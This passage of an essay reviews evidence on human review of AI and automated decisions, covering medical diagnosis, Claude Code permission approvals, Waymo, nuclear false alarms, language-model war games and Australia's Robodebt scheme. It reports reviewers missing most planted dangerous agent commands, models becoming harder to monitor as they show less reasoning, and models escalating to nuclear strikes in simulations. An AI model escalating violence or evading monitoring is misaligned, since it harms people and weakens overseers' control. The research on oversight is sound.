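Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these were tests of a human in the loop.

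On average, people and AI working together did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The combination did considerably better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), so AI usually improved people's decisions. But an organisation that cared only about the measured score would, on average, have done better using only the stronger of the two.

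The effect of combining people with AI depended on which did better alone, and this matters more than the average. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a single study, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, 4 points below the AI alone.

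The formula gives a minimum for each task. The AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time. People cut that to 10 per cent for the birds, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors, even if they never overturned a right answer. With the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 5 per cent of its right answers, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

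Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its explanation, made no significant difference, so adding more information to the screen may not improve review.

The AI in these experiments was much weaker than today's, and many participants were hired online for small tasks. If the effect of human review still depends on whether the human or the AI is more accurate, better AI will have increased the share of decisions where giving a human the final say lowers accuracy. But results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular courtroom or hospital.

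### Doctors and AI

A study of doctors offers better evidence about expert judgement. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made on 2,133 written cases with the answers of five language models. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Each doctor and model gave one diagnosis or a ranked list, and a formula pooled these, giving more weight to higher-ranked answers and to more accurate sources.

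Most of the models did better than the average physician, and all five pooled outperformed 85 per cent of the physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model's results, because the physicians failed on different cases. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list of five in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and a single physician had it in 30 to 38 per cent of those. Even for the model that missed least, a physician could supply the right answer in about a tenth of all cases. The models were more likely to agree with one another than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so a second model was a less independent check than a person.

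The physicians in this study were not reviewers, which may explain why its result appears to contradict the meta-analysis. They answered without seeing the models' answers and could not overrule them. The study measures what doctors know that a model does not, but it does not show how much of that knowledge they would still contribute after reading a model's confident answer.

The type of question also helped. There are tens of thousands of possible disorders, so people who get the diagnosis wrong tend to give different answers. As in the earlier virus example, a majority of eleven advisers who are each right 40 per cent of the time will usually be wrong on a yes-or-no question. If they are naming a disease, four or five will typically agree on the right one, while the other six or seven may each name a different one. A decision about whether to fire a missile is closer to the yes-or-no question.

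Zöller and colleagues warn that the improvement is probably an upper limit on what hospitals could expect. The cases were written descriptions that editors may have chosen for their teaching value, with fewer of the very common and very rare conditions that doctors see in practice. The better a model was, the less the physicians improved its results, so the benefit may be smaller with current models.

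A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI sent some scans to one radiologist and others to two, and also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

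Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. In the formula's terms, the catch rate rose while the false alarm rate stayed the same. Radiologists also had less reading to do.

The effect on cancers that screening missed was less clear. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 were diagnosed with breast cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group, and chance could easily explain a gap of that size. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer turned up afterwards. Many of the additional cancers therefore probably would not otherwise have come to light for at least two years. Finding them early could save lives, but it could also lead to treatment for some that would never have caused harm.

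The trial is strong evidence that AI can make radiologists better. It provides much less evidence about whether radiologists make the AI better, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. The trial also divided the work differently from most of the older experiments. The AI offered answers for radiologists to accept or reject, but it also determined which scans a second radiologist would read. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Those showed a gain on average, but with so few results it could have been chance.

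### Approving commands by the hundred

The most direct recent measurement of a catch rate comes from programming. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone shows little about how well users catch harmful requests, since most of the commands are probably safe.

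Anthropic therefore planted errors in a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check that Anthropic had built to block destructive or irreversible actions stopped 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

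This counts against the Oxford Uehiro Centre post's argument that a reviewer is worth having to refuse absurd outputs. The commands were absurd, and six out of seven testers let them through. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, and people whose own files were at risk might read more carefully.

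The testers stopped only six (5 per cent) of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The physicians, by contrast, had the right diagnosis in about a third of the cases that a language model missed. One likely reason is that the physicians worked through each case from the beginning, whereas the testers were busy with another task when the approval request appeared.

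Even a catch rate of 13.6 per cent can be better than nothing. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, users catch dangerous commands at the testers' rate, and they also reject 3 per cent of safe ones. By the formula, their review is worthwhile if a dangerous command does more than about 220 times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. If rejecting a safe command wastes a minute, a dangerous command would have to waste more than about three hours and 40 minutes, and deleting a company's database would waste far more than that. But a company that can use the automated check has to compare user review with that check, and on these figures users add almost nothing to it.

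People seem to look harder when the request is bigger. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for single commands. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often users catch errors. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if people are much more careful in those cases than the testers were, which the experiment did not measure.

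Reviewers of the most advanced models may also have less information to work with in future. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make these models possible to oversee are weakening, including how much of their reasoning they show.

### Fewer crashes and a closed freeway

Driverless taxis have removed the human from the loop. Waymo (2026) calculates that over 270 million miles without a driver, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were down 95 per cent, or 55 fewer. These figures work out to about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026, and about three serious or fatal ones instead of 58.

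The company has an interest in these figures, but an independent check found a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. The rate of crashes serious enough to require a police report was 68 per cent lower overall, though 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

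Putting safety drivers back in these driverless cars would be hard to justify based on average crash rates. The cars have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, so a safety driver who covered 30,000 miles a year would go nearly 50 years, on average, before having one to prevent. During that time, the driver could also cause a crash by grabbing the wheel when nothing was wrong.

In November 2026, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had driven into a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for active construction, where people and equipment might be in the road. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also describes a video of a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding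 back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its order covered only California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere.

People also drive into roadworks, so these incidents don't prove that human drivers would have done better. But they do show how a single software fault can cause the same failure in many cars, whereas human drivers who ignore the same barrier have usually made separate mistakes. Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, but Technopolis News reports that the problem had persisted after an earlier restriction and a round of fixes in May.

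Waymo says that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a comparison of injury crashes would not include them, however many there were. The cars can be far safer than human drivers on ordinary streets and still be dangerous in a situation that makes up a tiny fraction of their miles. Analysts found a related limit in an earlier version of the data, in which the cars drove only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Officials who were not reviewing individual driving decisions protected the road crews by stepping in after the cars had repeated the mistake.

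### Why average accuracy cannot settle the question of rare disasters

A test of average accuracy gives each case the same weight, so a catastrophe counts as one more wrong answer. Suppose a hypothetical system makes a million decisions a year. These include 10,000 ordinary errors, which do one unit of harm each, and on average one catastrophic error, which does a million units. An ordinary wrong override by a reviewer also does one unit. The table compares three invented reviewers with having no reviewer.

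| Reviewer | Ordinary mistakes a year | Catastrophes a year | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1 | 1,010,000 |
| Careful with routine cases: catches 50% of ordinary errors, wrongly overrides 0.3% of right decisions, stops no catastrophes | 7,970 | 1 | 1,007,970 |
| Nervous: catches 10% of ordinary errors, wrongly overrides 3% of right decisions, stops half of catastrophes | 38,700 | 0.5 | 538,700 |
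| Nervous and dangerous: the same, but also causes one catastrophe a year by overriding a right decision | 38,700 | 1.5 | 1,538,700 |

The nervous reviewer makes almost five times as many mistakes as the careful one but cuts the expected harm nearly in half. The last two reviewers would score almost the same on any accuracy test, since they differ in about one decision in a million, but the second does nearly three times as much harm as the first and is worse than having no reviewer.

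Vaccaro and colleagues make part of this point about their own results. They write that including people may be worthwhile even where AI is more accurate and cheaper, if people reduce the number of rare but very damaging errors, and they suggest scoring human-AI combinations by the expected harm from each kind of mistake. That is the right method, but it requires knowing how often reviewers stop catastrophic errors and how often they cause them, and almost none of the experiments measured these rates.

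Larger trials would not easily provide those numbers. The Swedish trial had more than 50,000 women in each group and recorded roughly 82 cancers between screenings in one and 93 in the other, too few to tell the two methods apart. Researchers would need more than 100 million women to collect as many cases of something a thousand times rarer. A long record without a disaster is also weaker evidence than it looks. If driverless cars have a certain kind of crash once in a billion miles on average, they have about a three-in-four chance of driving 270 million miles without one.

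Planting errors, as Anthropic did, solves part of the problem because researchers don't have to wait for a dangerous case to occur. They can test whether reviewers notice a particular kind of dangerous output, but not how reviewers would respond to a kind that nobody thought to plant. The method is also little help in identifying a reviewer who will one day overrule a correct warning with terrible results. Experiments can't reproduce the fear and pressure of deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, and people have faced that decision in reality only in a few crises and false alarms.

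## What people and machines do in military and nuclear crises

The best known of these false alarms reached a bunker near Moscow in the early hours of 26 September 1983. Officers there watched for American missiles by satellite. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean passenger jet three weeks earlier (*Nuclear false alarm*, Physics Today, 2016). The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to judge whether the United States had just started a nuclear war.

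### Five missiles

Stanislav Petrov heard a siren and saw the word "launch" on a red screen. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which is based on an interview with him, the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". It then reported four more missiles, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov's instructions were to tell his superiors and to rely on the computer readouts in deciding. No rule limited how long he could think, but any delay would leave the Soviet leadership with less time.

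He had several reasons to doubt the alert. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) quotes him telling the Washington Post that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Radar operators told him they had registered nothing, although the protocol treated them only as a support service. He also found the alert suspiciously strong, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure one could pass them all under those conditions.

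Petrov phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he was right. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight on cloud tops as a launch, and that the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

Petrov was less certain than his legend suggests, and later put the odds that the warning was real at 50-50. He also believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm, because they were professional soldiers taught to obey orders, while he was the only one on the team with a civilian education. If he was right, the outcome depended on who happened to be on duty.

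Nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a different report. The BBC thinks they would almost certainly have retaliated. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have used nuclear weapons without confirming one system's warning with others, such as ground radar. The mission had an interest in defending Soviet procedures, but it may have been right, because an American false alarm four years before the Soviet one went much further up the chain of command without causing a launch.

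Petrov used knowledge from outside the system about how a nuclear war would probably begin. Such knowledge was also available in October 1960, when a radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made an attack unlikely. A computer programmed to require radar confirmation of satellite warnings would also have stopped Petrov's alarm. But somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and the Soviet protocol favored the opposite approach.

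### Two thousand two hundred missiles

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a huge Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces the account of Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA. At three in the morning a military assistant phoned President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that 250 missiles were coming. Brzezinski knew the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, and he asked for confirmation. The assistant called back and reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to phone Carter, the assistant called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

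Historians disagree about which false alarm woke him. Kimball (2019) places the call in June 1980, when NORAD's computers produced a similar warning.

According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers when the simulation "inexplicably" passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Many accounts, including one by the Union of Concerned Scientists, say instead that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive calls this a distortion. It made a poorly understood machine fault sound like a simple human error.

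Petrov's best reason for doubt, that the warning did not look like the start of a real nuclear war, would not have helped that night. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the display had every sign of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. An officer who considered how a nuclear war would really begin would have become more convinced that the attack was real. The warning also appeared at four separate command centres, which made a local fault seem unlikely. But all four were showing the same false data, so their agreement added no evidence of an attack.

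Independent evidence exposed the error. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. By then, bomber crews had boarded their planes. Ten fighters and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off, without the president aboard.

NORAD's computers regularly sent messages that listed the number of incoming missiles as 000. In June 1980, a fault set off alarms by replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the messages showed first 2 missiles and then 200. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip, although the chip did not fail again in tests. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that other malfunctions might cause more false alerts. Brown trusted the people who read the data, and he said there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be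 taken".

That was too confident. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the same alerts could have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Even careful reviewers can add danger while they check an alert. When American crews started their engines as a precaution, Soviet officers might see preparations for an attack and order precautions of their own. When reporters asked whether this could set off a chain reaction, a Pentagon official would not rule it out.

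### What survival cannot prove

General George Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991, credited the peaceful end of the Cold War to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention". He suspected that divine intervention contributed most, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. We cannot tell from the record alone how much was due to skill.

Suppose the world has had ten alarms that could have led to nuclear war, and people prevented war every time. This record doesn't show that people will always succeed, because people who succeed only 74 per cent of the time would still succeed ten times in a row about one time in twenty. That success rate would be terrible if each failure could destroy a civilisation.

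The record is also biased, because a nuclear war might have left few people to study it. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each face ten alarms. If people stop 90 per cent of the alarms from leading to war, about 350 worlds avoid it, compared with about 900 if they stop 99 per cent. Historians in every surviving world would see the same perfect record. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) applies this idea, known as survivorship bias, to the belief that a moral taboo prevents nuclear war. The taboo may be weaker than it looks, because we have only seen crises in which it held.

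Every one of these alarms was false, so an officer who dismissed all warnings without reading them would have the same record as one who judged each warning carefully. Because nobody has ever had to recognise a real nuclear attack, we don't know how often people would override a correct warning. That matters to any government that relies on the threat of retaliation.

People have also caused some near misses. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US ships forced a Soviet submarine to dive, and its captain became convinced that war had broken out. He was ready to fire a nuclear torpedo, Sweeney writes, but three officers had to agree and one refused. People often cite this as a triumph of human judgement, but the captain's judgement had failed, and the requirement for a unanimous decision allowed one officer to prevent the launch.

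### The crew that misread its screens

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was one of the first to carry AEGIS, a system that tracks aircraft and missiles and can guide weapons to them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that AEGIS worked correctly and identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported it as a descending military one, and nobody corrected the mistake in time.

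The crew of the USS Vincennes was under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. People who expect an attack can mistake harmless data for signs of one.

The shooting is close to a wrong override with a catastrophic result. But unlike an officer who rejects a system's advice and strikes a clinic, the crew seems to have failed to take in the correct information rather than considered and dismissed it. A rule that told them to trust the system more might not have helped unless it also made the information harder to miss.

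### One kind of machine, two doctrines

The US Army's Patriot system is similar to the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify an aircraft or missile and propose a target for a person to engage. In their most automatic mode, both can fire on their own while a person watches and can stop them. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the Army and the Navy used such similar systems so differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for Patriot, on the grounds that crews would have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews too little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War, and crews learned to react fast and trust the system.

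During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified aircraft from the American-led coalition, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person in the loop confirmed the engagement. But the Army had trained that person to behave much like a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can intervene but doesn't approve each engagement.

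The Navy preferred human decisions. Several sailors share the work of identifying an aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual, from three years after Flight 655, warns that the equipment that checks whether an aircraft is friendly may be faulty. But it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume that the aircraft is an enemy. A crew can be properly sceptical of its machines and still be too ready to shoot, because scepticism does not settle how to treat an aircraft that nobody can identify.

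Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine and training can create a bias towards the machine or the person, and that neither bias removes the risk. The comparison cannot show which bias is safer. The Navy's error killed about a hundred times as many people as the Army's, but mainly because an airliner carries more people than a fighter. Nobody has published how many correct decisions each service made, so error rates cannot be calculated from the accidents.

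### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Researchers have few real nuclear crises to study, so they also simulate them. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear strikes. These models are now old, and the study is useful mainly as the start of a line of research.

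Rivera's experiment did not show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the game, each team advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. The team first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese sailors. For its second move, the team had to plan a response. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating teams of experts.

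GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for 10 and 9 actions respectively. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. Payne summarises the study as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people, but Lamparth and colleagues claim only that models can be.

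The simulated teams were less varied than real ones. Their discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A government that used such a model instead of a group of advisers would lose the kind of disagreement that stopped the Soviet submarine from firing.

### Twenty-one nuclear duels

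Kenneth Payne of King's College London set more recent models against one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced what they would do and separately chose their actual move. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and told only the model that had made the choice.

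At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed off only a quarter of the time.

In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession. This seems to fit Runciman's argument that only people can sense when they should not be in the contest. But the game always declared a winner and offered no reward for leaving, so it is weak evidence about a model instructed to keep a country safe.

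Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It was so cautious without a deadline that it lost all four of its games against the other models, but with one it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one game, it ordered strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and a simulated accident turned them into all-out war. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it behaved with them.

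The instructions also pushed the models towards conflict. Payne made one of the two leaders inclined to take risks, and in some scenarios he told a player that its opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated under those conditions was partly playing the role it had been given.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method and collected many more answers. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on how far to escalate in a crisis. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, producing about 380,000 responses. The models chose from a fixed list of options, whose order changed each time.

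In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of responses, depending on the model. The low rate of use doesn't necessarily contradict Payne's result, because it is a share of responses, whereas his is a share of games. If each side had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, a crisis of 15 turns would have about a 45 per cent chance of including at least one use. That is half of what Payne found, and the rivalry and the instructions in his games probably account for much of the difference.

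The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A presidential adviser who asked only once would see one confident recommendation and no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear strategies and the models often referred to those strategies.

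They had no human answers for comparison, and people can also make alarming choices in war games. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite games in which experienced officers and officials could hack an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

Simulations can reveal that a model's advice depends on things that should not matter, such as which run an official happens to see. But they poorly predict what a government would do, because human players know that nobody will die, and a model in a game has no official reading its advice and deciding whether to follow it. A government with a human in the loop would need to know whether people make better or worse decisions with a model's recommendation than without one, and none of these studies measured that.

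### Throwing away the steering wheel

A government might remove people from nuclear decisions even if it believed they had better judgement than machines. In the game of chicken that Lewis and Runciman discussed, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because now only the other driver can prevent the crash.

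An automatic launch system does the same for a state. Suppose a rival loses 10 by giving way to a threat, 1,000 if it resists and nuclear war follows, and nothing if it resists and the threat proves empty. The rival should resist as long as it thinks the chance of war is below 1 per cent. It may well think so if a president would have to order the launch, knowing that millions of their own citizens would die as a result. If a machine will launch automatically, the rival has much more reason to give way.

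But the machine can also launch by mistake. If it has a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so, and its owner also loses 1,000 in a war, the expected loss is 10 a year. That cancels the benefit of winning one concession every year. If both states install such a machine, neither can back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more believable. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Some participants read a vague threat, others an explicit nuclear threat, and others a nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats were more believable than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. There was some evidence in all three samples that automation added to the effect, but it was not consistent.

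So the incentive Runciman described seems real but modest. The automated threat also had drawbacks for the country making it, because it made the public more hostile to nuclear disarmament and keener on military spending than a vague threat did. These were answers to a survey about an imaginary war, and a cabinet in a real one might react very differently.

### Too little time to doubt

The speed of a missile attack gives governments another reason to take people out of the loop. American satellites of the 1970s could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning, but a missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive within a few minutes. Petrov had to wait 23 minutes to be sure he was right, which is too long for a government that must launch before the first missile lands.

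American officials disagreed about whether to plan for such a launch. In 1979 William Odom, the military assistant in Gates's story, argued against firing missiles in response to electronic warnings because he did not think the warning systems were good enough. Another National Security Archive collection includes his memorandum and a directive by President Reagan that kept launch on warning as an option, to keep Moscow "uncertain". This uncertainty may deter the other side, but it also gives its officers more reason to believe a false alarm.

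The Soviet Union tried to solve the problem with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once somebody switched it on, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker if it detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership. The officers would still have made the final decision, but with almost no information apart from what the system gave them.

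Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch by mistake, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning. However, it could not pressure an adversary into backing down, because the Soviet government kept it secret and a threat can't influence an adversary who doesn't know about it.

Supporters of AI in early warning hope that it will give leaders more time by sorting through sensor data faster and raising fewer false alarms. That would be an improvement, and it would not require handing over the decision. But there have been no nuclear attacks from which an AI could learn. An earlier Soviet program, VRYAN, estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that officials gave it mainly data that confirmed their fears, and that its results contributed to a second nuclear scare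 in late 1983. With such data, VRYAN could not provide an independent check on those fears.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some commitment of this kind. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

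These promises are valuable because they reject the strategy of giving up control to make a threat more credible. But they are hard to verify, since no government lets a rival inspect its launch procedures, and they cover only the final decision. Petrov had full control over his decision, but almost everything he knew about the reported attack came from a computer. An AI that assesses warnings or drafts options for a president could shape the decision just as strongly without breaking any promise.

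Governments have agreed on less about other weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution to hold further talks on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

Armed forces use AI to find targets. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI had helped to identify targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its suggestions. Without published figures on how many of the AI's errors they catch, outsiders cannot tell whether the checkers tend to question the system, as Petrov did, or trust it, as the Patriot crews did.

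Anthropic, one of the US government's AI suppliers, refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a threat to the national security supply chain and banned both it and businesses that used its products from government contracts, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), an essay that strongly opposes the government's AI policy.

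The government can reasonably argue that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how a country defends itself. But Anthropic's refusal was also a kind of human check, since people making the technology declined to take part. Like soldiers' refusal to fire on a crowd, it is a weak check if the people who refuse are easy to replace. Dispatches reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI quickly stepped in. It also doubts that the ban can last, because Anthropic's models are so deeply embedded in government systems. If that is right, the company's bargaining power comes from the government's dependence on its AI, and a government that wanted to avoid such constraints would make sure to have several suppliers.

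## What happened when governments relied on automated judgement

Armed forces publish little about how well their AI performs. The record on welfare systems is fuller, because people who lose money to a faulty one can complain, appeal and sue. Inquiries into two large failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, show whether automation improved the government's decisions, whether anyone could correct its mistakes, and how long that took.

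### How Robodebt invented debts

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

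Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings recipients declared with employers' reports to the tax office. But an employer's report often gave only a total for the year. If a recipient didn't respond to a letter about a mismatch, or couldn't explain it, the department's computers divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income.

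Suppose a woman is out of work for 26 weeks and correctly declares no earnings. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. The system averages her $26,000 in earnings over the whole year and records $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was unemployed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of the real rules), she appears to have been overpaid $450 in each of those fortnights, or $5,850 in all. She owes nothing, but with a 10 per cent penalty the demand comes to $6,435.

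Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many recipients' earnings varied, partly because of government policy. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Professor Peter Whiteford points out that Australia had amended its welfare law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. He thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he noticed the averaging in 2017.

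### What the officers used to do

The department had compared the same two sets of records for years before Robodebt. Each year, officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches by reading the file, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for exact dates and pay. Robodebt's designers wanted to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken the officers more than 40 years at that pace.

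So the department removed the officers from the process. After fully launching the online system in September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week, leaving off the compliance team's phone number to make people respond online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how the department calculated and announced debts in this phase.

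In trials the year before, only about 40 per cent of people had contacted the department, so it had good reason to expect that it would average the income of most recipients. Some had moved house and never saw the letter. Others logged on and correctly confirmed their annual earnings, without knowing that the system would use the figure to create a debt. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

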